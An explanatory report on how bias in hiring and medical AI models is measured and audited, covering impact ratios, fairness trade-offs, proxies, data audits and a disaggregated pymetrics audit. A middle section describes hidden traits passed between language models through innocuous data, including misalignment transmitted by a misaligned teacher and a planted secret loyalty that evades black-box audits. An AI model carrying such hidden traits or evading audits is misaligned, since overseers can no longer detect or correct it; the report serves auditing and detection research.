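# Why biased AI models escape detection and what current methods can find

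## What is a biased model, and what would count as detecting the bias?

A biased AI model is one whose decisions or answers shift systematically with some attribute of the input, such as a person's sex, age or dialect. Each output can look reasonable on its own. Suppose a model scores job applications and forwards those above a cutoff to a recruiter. If it rejects a capable woman, there may be many innocent explanations, and the same may be true of the next woman it rejects. The bias shows only across many decisions, so an auditor needs a way to compare them.

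### From data to weights

The makers of such a model start with past applications and a record of whom the recruiters hired. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which begin at random values. A training program computes scores for a batch of applications, measures how far they are from the recorded decisions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the scores closely match the records and so reflect whatever preferences the past recruiters had. The finished model consists of the weights, without the applications used to train it.

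In the simplest kind of model, each input has one weight, so an auditor could look up the weight for "female". A neural network, the design behind today's language models, passes each input through many layers of weights, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others. If an input passes through two weights in a row, for example, its effect is their product. Weights of −2 and 3 lower a score as much as weights of 2 and −3, so an auditor who sees only one of them can't tell whether the input raises or lowers the score. A large language model has billions of weights, and the same ones help to process applications of every kind, so the bias is a property of the whole computation rather than of any single weight.

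### Bias and unfairness

Lawyers, statisticians and engineers use the word differently. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, separate a useful tendency from a statistical error and both from discrimination. An autocorrect program that prefers "the" to "teh" has a tendency, and would be worthless without it. They imagine two identical loaded dice. A gambler uses one to cheat; a school class uses the other after its teacher has offered better grades for rolling sixes by any means the pupils can devise. Both dice lean towards six, but only the gambler's leaning is unfair to anyone. (Engineers also give the name "bias" to a constant inside a neural network, which is a different matter again.)

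The neutral sense of bias, a systematic shift, works best for detection because an auditor can measure it. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate question that depends on the job, the law and moral argument.

Suppose a hospital uses the screening model to find nurses, and applicants without a nursing licence score far lower than applicants with one. This large, systematic shift in scores is legitimate because the job requires a licence. Suppose the model also takes points off when an application mentions a women's rugby club, but not when it mentions a men's. This is also a systematic shift in scores, but nothing about nursing justifies it.

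Many requirements fall between these two. A lifting test will turn away more women than men, and whether it is legitimate depends on how much lifting the job involves. Guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) treat a selection procedure that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for instance with data showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. If two procedures work equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse effect.

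This standard is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November. The statute that makes employers liable for disparate impact would stay in force. The dispute is about what follows from a gap between groups, not how to calculate it.

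### Four measures

Say 100 women and 100 men apply, and the model forwards 30 of the women and 50 of the men. The selection rate is the share of a group that moves forward, here 30% for women and 50% for men. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact.

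New York City requires the same calculation for automated hiring tools. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), prescribes it for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the calculation replaces the selection rate with the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. When a group is small, one selection can change the ratio substantially. In the department's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, just under the warning line. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The EEOC therefore tells its readers to consider statistical significance and small numbers along with the ratio.

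Error rates take into account whether the applicants could do the job. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it forwards. If 40 of the 100 women are qualified and the model rejects 16 of them, their false negative rate is 40%. If 50 of the men are qualified and it rejects 10, theirs is 20%, and the gap is 20 percentage points. These rates are hard to measure in practice because an employer sees how the people it hired turned out but seldom learns anything about the people it rejected.

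The remaining measure is how decisions change when only one attribute changes. In a paired test, the auditor submits each application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, with every other word the same. If the decisions differ for 8 applications in 100, and 7 of those 8 go against the woman's version, the name made the difference. The test works without anyone knowing who was qualified. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) applied a broader version to a model that predicts from US census records who earns more than $50,000, using it as a stand-in for hiring software. Barach set sex, race and age together to the values of the favoured groups and scored each person again. The outcome changed for 8.0% of the people, and for 0.90% a rejection became an acceptance.

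A selection rate measures outcomes for a group, whereas a paired test checks how the model responds to an input. A model that applies the hospital's lifting requirement and ignores names would pass the paired test on names but could still produce an impact ratio of 0.6.

### When the measures disagree

The base rate is the share of a group that really has the relevant property, here the ability to do the job. When base rates differ between groups, a model can do well on one measure and badly on another without malfunctioning. The table gives invented counts for two models screening the same 200 people.

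| | Equal-precision model, group A | Equal-precision model, group B | Equal-rates model, group A | Equal-rates model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Forwarded | 50 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Forwarded and qualified | 40 | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision (share of those forwarded who are qualified) | 80% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
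| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% | 8% | 26.7% |

The equal-precision model's recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and qualified people in both are equally likely to be rejected. But it fails the four-fifths rule badly, and an unqualified member of group A is three times as likely to be forwarded as an unqualified member of group B. The equal-rates model achieves a perfect impact ratio by forwarding 20 unqualified people from group B and 4 from group A, and it rejects qualified members of group A more often.

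Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties these quantities together. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For the equal-precision model, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.067 in group B. The rates differ because the base rates differ, while precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups. In general, an imperfect model cannot equalize precision and both error rates across groups whose base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that express probabilities. It considers three conditions: a given score means the same likelihood in every group,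 truly positive cases receive the same average score in every group, and so do truly negative cases. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. This applies to human judges as well as software.

Both papers were prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova's equation implies that when these rates differ, an imperfect score whose high-risk rating is equally accurate for both groups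 cannot also have the same error rates for both.

There are partial ways around the theorem. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration, meaning that a score indicates the same likelihood in each group, only of the scores, and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions that follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. No single cutoff closes the gap in error rates. A separate cutoff for each group can, but it means treating people with the same score differently. The paper also suggests choosing the measure by how an error would harm the person, using false positives where the decision is detention and false negatives where a test only triggers a second look. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can find the equal-precision model either biased or unbiased.

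### Proxies

Deleting the gender field from every application does not remove the bias, because the model can still use proxies. These are inputs that carry information about an attribute without naming it, such as a college, a sport, a gap in employment or a turn of phrase. Several weak proxies can together be strong evidence. Suppose half the applicants are women, and an application has five features that are each twice as common among women as among men. If the features vary independently within each sex, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. If past recruiters marked women down, training the model to reproduce their decisions will adjust its weights to use these features, even if it has no concept of gender.

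The scoring rules that Kleinberg and colleagues analyse don't use a person's group, but they can still be biased between groups. Barach's experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect. Barach set sex, race and age to the favoured values and corrected every decision that changed as a result. This raised the model's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for non-white people, both still well below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the test had counted as merit. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in income. In the records, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men earned above the line, so a model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would have an impact ratio of 0.36 for women. Whether education is a qualification or a proxy for sex depends on the job, and a feature can easily be both.

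Deleting the field also hinders the auditor, who needs to know each applicant's group to compute selection rates. The DCWP's worked example excludes 250 people from the calculation because their sex or race is unknown.

### What an auditor can see

What an auditor can find depends on their access to the model and its training data. With the training data, an auditor can count how often past recruiters hired women and look for skewed or planted examples, but this doesn't show what the model learned from them. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model applications of their choice and see its decisions. That is enough for paired tests; Barach's method needs two queries per applicant. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an application. An auditor could then check whether the model internally infers an applicant's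 sex, and alter that part of the computation to see whether the scores change.

Records of real decisions show who applied, which group each applicant belonged to and who moved forward. They reflect how the system worked in actual use, including the mix of applicants it attracted, but they do not allow experiments. New York's rule requires audits to use such records, which the DCWP calls historical data, and permits test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. Different parties often hold the records and the model's weights. An employer may have the records and its software supplier the weights, while an outside researcher may have neither.

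### Three tasks of detection

An audit works like a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the attribute makes no difference, gathers decisions, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen very rarely, the auditor rejects the assumption and reports a bias. The auditor can report bias in a model that has none (a false alarm) or find no bias in a model that has one (a miss). These errors are separate from the model's own errors about applicants. Auditors usually fix the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. The chance of catching a real bias, known as statistical power, depends on the size of the bias and the number of cases, so a small audit can miss a large bias.

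How hard it is to detect bias depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Confirming a suspected bias is easiest. If someone believes the model marks down women, for example, the auditor knows which attribute to vary, chooses a measure and runs one test.

To find a bias that nobody suspects, an auditor has to test many attributes, and each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests of harmless attributes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of real biases it misses. It is better to treat every hit as a suspicion and confirm it on new applications. Neither approach helps with an attribute the auditor didn't think to test. Barach acknowledges that the method detects the influence of only those proxies an auditor supplies.

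Showing that a model has no bias is harder still. Finding no bias in a test is not enough, because a weak test will find none in almost any model. The auditor has to start by assuming that the bias is at least a certain size, say two percentage points, and then collect enough decisions to rule that out. Success supports a claim only about one attribute, one size of effect and the kinds of application in the sample. No finite set of tests can cover every attribute and every application anyone might write. Some attributes should also affect the output, as when the nursing licence is missing from an application to the hospital. A claim that a model has no bias therefore needs a list of the attributes that should make no difference, written before the testing starts.

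## Is a biased model harder to catch than tainted data?

An auditor who suspects a hiring model of bias could examine its training data, which consists of past applications and hiring decisions, instead of the model itself. This seems easier at first because a dataset is finite. With enough time, or a language model to do the reading, the auditor can go through every record, count how often recruiters hired each group, and trace a suspicious record to whoever supplied it.

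A model has no such list of contents, because it will respond to any input. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe more than a billion different applications, and free text has no limit. Suppose the model marks down applicants who have volunteered for a particular charity, and only 1 in 100,000 applicants have done so. An auditor who sends it 10,000 realistic applications has less than a 10% chance of including even one that mentions the charity, and one low score would not prove bias. A paired test would reveal the bias, but only if someone had already thought of testing for the charity. The training data should contain enough rejected volunteers to teach the model the pattern, so a program that lists the words most closely associated with rejection could find the charity without anyone suspecting it first.

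Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) defend part of this claim in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, arguing that the best time to deal with bias from data is before training. Their audit covers every record and has to run only once for each dataset and task, whereas a model audit has to start again with each new model.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) compared the two approaches on a model with a hidden loyalty. Questioning the model found nothing unless the auditor knew whom it favoured, while reading samples of the training set exposed the planted examples. Those examples were recognizably harmful, which gave data inspection an advantage.

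### What data auditors look for

The simplest check is a count. It might show that a hospital's recruiters interviewed 20% of the licensed men who applied for nursing jobs but only 12% of the licensed women with similar experience. Counts also reveal groups that are too small to learn from. A file with only 40 applicants over 60 contains little evidence of how people that age perform.

An auditor can also check the labels, the recorded answers that a model is meant to match, such as the recruiters' decisions in the hospital's file. The auditor can remove the names from a sample of old applications, have experienced recruiters judge them again, and compare the new decisions with the recorded ones. If the new recruiters would have interviewed many of the rejected women but few of the rejected men, the labels are suspect, even if the file is complete and includes as many women as men.

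Auditors also check where each record came from and who labelled it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in an open collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays that computer scientists had assembled, image sharpness and contrast alone could partly distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this flaw.

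Sharpness is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University describes how one might arise. A cancer clinic often puts a ruler next to a lesion to track its growth, and a general skin clinic doesn't. A model trained on photographs from both can learn to associate rulers with cancer, which doesn't help a patient who photographs a lesion with a smartphone. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test images usually come from the same clinics. In experiments on 13 medical datasets, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that such shortcuts frequently led to overestimates of model performance, by up to 20% on average.

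Auditors who read by hand have to sample large datasets. A random sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one tainted record if 1% of the dataset is tainted, but a 3% chance if 1 record in 10,000 is. The advantage of a finite dataset therefore depends on having a program that can process all of it and on knowing what the program should compute.

### A tool for medical datasets

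Drenkow and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), built a tool called G-AUDIT that calculates how much risk each possible shortcut poses. It uses the inputs (such as photographs), their labels, and recorded attributes, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, to compute two numbers for each attribute.

The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. G-AUDIT uses mutual information,

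MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A),

where A is the attribute, Y is the label, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of all lesions in a dataset are malignant. The uncertainty about a lesion is then 1 bit, as for a coin toss. If half the images come from a cancer clinic, where 80% are malignant, and half from a general clinic, where 20% are, knowing the clinic leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The clinic's utility is 0.28.

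The second number, detectability, measures how well a program can infer the attribute from the input. A model that receives only photographs can't use the clinic's name, however well it may predict cancer, unless the photographs contain some trace of the clinic. To measure this, the researchers divide the dataset into parts, train a small neural network on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and test it on the part they left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, then use mutual information again to compare the predictions with the true values.

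This procedure could mislead if older patients had more malignant lesions, because a network that had only detected cancer might appear to detect age. The researchers therefore train separate networks on malignant and benign cases when the disease affects the image, as it does here.

Researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing attributes. Both of the method's measures are near 0 when there is no relationship, and higher values mean a stronger one.

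| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes with the highest combined risk, image size and year, have nothing to do with the patient and probably reflect the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could still infer the original size.

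In the example of the two clinics, a utility of only 0.05 would correspond to malignancy rates of about 63% and 37%. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, made it agree with the label to a chosen degree, and trained new models. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. At the utilities in the table, the worst-case loss in AUC was about 0.2. This is a large loss, although few real settings would reverse a shortcut completely.

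The score of zero for skin colour means only that skin colour didn't help to predict malignancy in this collection. A model could still perform worse on dark skin if it had seen few examples of it, and counting the examples in each group would be a better way to check for that.

G-AUDIT's second test used 5,201 annotated passages from medical records, in which doctors' wording might stigmatize a patient. In two of three labelling tasks, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. There could still be a racial gap, because specialty can be a proxy for both race and sex. About 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women. The audit ranks specialty as a risk, but someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether it is a legitimate input. Any attribute with high scores needs the same review, because a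 real symptom of the disease would also score highly.

G-AUDIT is also limited to assessing the attributes on its list. If nobody recorded which photographs contain a ruler, the ruler won't appear in the results. The tool's predecessor, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably detected nearly imperceptible marks, but the researchers had inserted the marks themselves and knew what to measure.

False alarms are also a problem. *ShortKit-ML* used artificial data to compare 12 methods for finding shortcuts, and three of them flagged a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five detected the weakest shortcut, so this rule would have missed it.

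A data audit produces hypotheses about what a model might learn, and there is some evidence that these hypotheses are good. In a third test, Drenkow and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, then measured how easily they could recover each attribute from the model's internal activity. Ease of recovery correlated strongly with detectability, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the method of prediction. But a model can carry information about an attribute without using it in its decisions, so only a test of the model can show whether it is biased.

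### Signals that readers can't see

Inspecting data can fail to catch tainted records because they may not look suspicious to anyone. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that matched a strict numerical format, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on them. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before the training. For comparison, they also trained students on numbers from a copy that had not been given the instruction.

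The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems instead of numbers. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its student became misaligned too, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment.

Cloud and colleagues looked for the traits in the data by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and giving models examples from it to learn from in their prompts. None of these methods reliably revealed what the teacher preferred. A recruiter's prejudice can be detected by counting whom the recruiter hired, but the teacher's lists of numbers don't mention owls, so there is no similar count to make.

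Transmission depended on the teacher and student having a common origin. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Whether a file is tainted can therefore depend on which model is trained on it.

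Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. For any input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is proportional to

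dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Nothing here requires the input to mention owls. If the student starts from different weights, d no longer describes the difference between the models, and the argument fails.

Later studies found other ways a trait can pass between models. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) had a teacher paraphrase ordinary sentences without changing their meaning, and two of five animal preferences transferred strongly. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student learned from scores given by a judge model and picked up the judge's preference, although the researchers detected no transfer from a judge built on a different model. An auditor who read only the text would be unlikely to find these preferences.

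The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in open models only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains the results for GPT models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through repeated rounds of training. The traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

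One of Nief and colleagues' results also shows how a model audit could miss a bias. They trained a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model that had been made to favor wolves. When a test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without the introduction, 12.9% did, not far above the 8.9% baseline. An auditor who left it out could easily have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

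Data auditors have since gained a better tool. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, assume that if an instruction shaped a set of numbers, giving the original model the same instruction should make those numbers more likely. Their method, SALVE, searches for an instruction with this effect by adjusting a block of numerical values that takes the place of an instruction. It then has the model put the block into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven methods that searched for the text in other ways never did.

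SALVE also recovered preferences from datasets that had failed to change the student, so finding a signal in the data doesn't mean that a model has learned it. The method needs the base model's weights, and Hu and colleagues tried it only on datasets built to carry a hidden trait. Some of the recovered text was invented. For example, one instruction recovered from data chosen to encourage flattery included an irrelevant passage about carbohydrates. Gradients, the weight adjustments that a piece of training data would produce, are another promising lead. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that they correlated with the internal change that had given the teacher its trait. Training one model to imitate another can even help an auditor by amplifying a hidden preference, as in *Distill to Detect* (2026).

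Experts can read training data and still fail to predict what a model will learn from it, even when the data contains no hidden signal. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, gave 21 machine-learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often chose a behaviour that two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had selected datasets with surprising effects, so these figures are weak evidence about typical data.

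### Accurate records, wrong target

A model can also learn a bias from a dataset in which every entry is true. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

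Checking the cost entries for errors would not have revealed the problem, because the money had really been spent. The mistake was using cost as the label when the purpose was to find illness. Statisticians call this label bias, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the program as a well-known case. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding comes from one program at one academic medical centre, although Obermeyer and colleagues describe the program as typical of its industry.

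Some tests of the model would have missed the problem too. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing its accuracy between the groups would have found nothing wrong. A paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would find no difference in any program that doesn't receive race as an input. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) says the program "was competently predicting the wrong thing" and warns that an audit can end up certifying an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen what to predict.

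Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the program's scores with a separate measure of health, signs of uncontrolled illness. A data auditor can make a similar comparison before training if the file records illness as well as cost. The team behind AEquity, a tool for auditing medical datasets, tried this on a sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers of Black and white people. They compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased one. They already had reason to suspect cost from Obermeyer and colleagues' work. An auditor without that knowledge would first have to ask what the label was meant to measure, and no calculation on the cost column would prompt that question.

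### When each is easier to catch

The claim also depends on the auditor having the data, and outsiders rarely have it. The medical records in the G-AUDIT study could identify patients, so only Johns Hopkins had access to them. The FDA did not, even though its staff co-wrote the study. An outside researcher can often send inputs to a finished model, even if its maker would never share the training data. Even the company that deploys a model may have only part of the data. An employer that adapts a purchased language model for hiring can audit its own past applications, but the model may have learned a bias from text that only the supplier has seen.

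Tainted data is easier to catch than a biased model when the auditor has all the data, the taint is recognizable in the records, and nobody yet knows which attribute matters. A program can then search every record, while an auditor of the model has to guess which inputs to try. Such cases include a prejudiced recruiter's decisions, openly harmful planted examples, and shortcuts that someone has recorded as attributes.

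If an auditor already suspects a particular attribute, examining the model is usually better than examining the data, because paired tests can directly measure the attribute's effect on decisions. The auditor also has to examine the model, or the decisions it led to, when the training data is unavailable or contains a signal that nobody can read. Auditing the health-care program also required a measure of illness that was independent of the program's target.

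An auditor with access to both the data and the model can use the data to decide what to test. After the skin-lesion audit, for example, the obvious next step would be to photograph the same lesions with different cameras and see whether the model's diagnoses change.

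## How can a hiring system pass a bias audit and still disadvantage a group?

A company that has used a screening model for a year has a record of its decisions on thousands of real applicants. An outcome audit compares those decisions between groups. The auditor doesn't need access to the model or its training data, so an employer can audit software it bought. The result depends heavily on which decisions the auditor combines, so a system can pass overall while failing badly in particular jobs or stages of hiring.

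### The steps of an outcome audit

The auditor first decides which jobs and dates to cover. Many screening models give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, so the auditor also decides what counts as being selected. The auditor then sorts the applicants into groups, often using answers from a voluntary survey, calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, and checks whether any ratio falls below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8.

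*Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the auditing firm BABL AI, describes an audit of this kind for pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. pymetrics did the calculations, and BABL AI reviewed them. The calculations were based on decisions from 2022, with a score of at least 50 out of 100 treated as success, and excluded 200,486 applicants of unknown sex and race. Native American applicants had the highest selection rate of any racial group, 56.6%, but they made up less than 2% of the sample, so the comparison was with white applicants, whose rate was 55.4%. The rate for Black applicants was 50.7%, which gave an impact ratio of 0.915, and the software passed.

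A low ratio can also arise by chance, so auditors add a significance test. Suppose a model recommends 600 of 1,000 white applicants for a job and 80 of 200 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.67. The two-proportion z-test compares this gap with the gaps that chance would typically produce if the model treated both groups alike:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], where p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂)/(n₁ + n₂).

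s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined, 680/1,200 = 0.567. The square root is the typical size of a chance gap, 0.038. The observed gap of 0.20 is 5.2 times as large, so z is 5.2. At the usual false alarm rate of 5%, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction.

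If the job had attracted only 20 white and 5 Black applicants, and the model had recommended 12 and 2 of them, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only 0.8. But with very large numbers of applicants, almost any gap is statistically significant. In the pymetrics audit, z is about 9 for the gap between men (56.1%) and women (54.7%), although the women's impact ratio is 0.975. Using both tests identifies gaps that are large and unlikely to be due to chance.

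### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose the same company uses a second model for a different job, with the same numbers of applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

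An auditor who pools the two jobs finds an impact ratio of 0.91 and a z of 1.8, so the system passes both tests. But the Black applicants for job 1 don't benefit when the other model favours different people.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap even when the same group is disadvantaged in every job. Suppose 800 Black and 200 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the model recommends 60% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones. For an office job, 200 Black and 800 white people apply, and the model recommends 30% and 40%. Both jobs have an impact ratio of 0.75 and fail the four-fifths rule. But in the pooled figures, the model recommends 54% of Black applicants and only 48% of white applicants. Black applicants seem to have the advantage because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also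 create a gap where none exists, if two groups are treated equally in every job but one applies mostly for the more selective jobs.

### pymetrics, position by position

The audit that pymetrics passed pooled figures across jobs and employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) disaggregated the company's records. pymetrics gave them data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

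Applicants for these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its published research. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applications. A typical position attracted thousands of applications, so employers were unlikely to consider those the model didn't recommend.

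The researchers tested each position separately because the US guidelines assess discrimination in one employer's hiring for one job. They counted a result as adverse impact only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio of pooled rates | Average of position ratios | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them |
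|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.870 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.839 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.916 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.962 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

All four groups pass when the rates are pooled across positions. The results for individual positions are much worse for Black and Asian applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, 136 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact, but some of these would be false alarms.

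The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the tests' p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The researchers ranked the p-values from smallest to largest and found the highest rank k at which the p-value was no more than 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. They accepted that result and every result with a smaller p-value. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.00006 for the first p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of accepted results, which would be about 4 of the 82 positions. They note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

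The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.87% of all the applications Black applicants submitted. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes this as 26% of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied for at least one of the positions.

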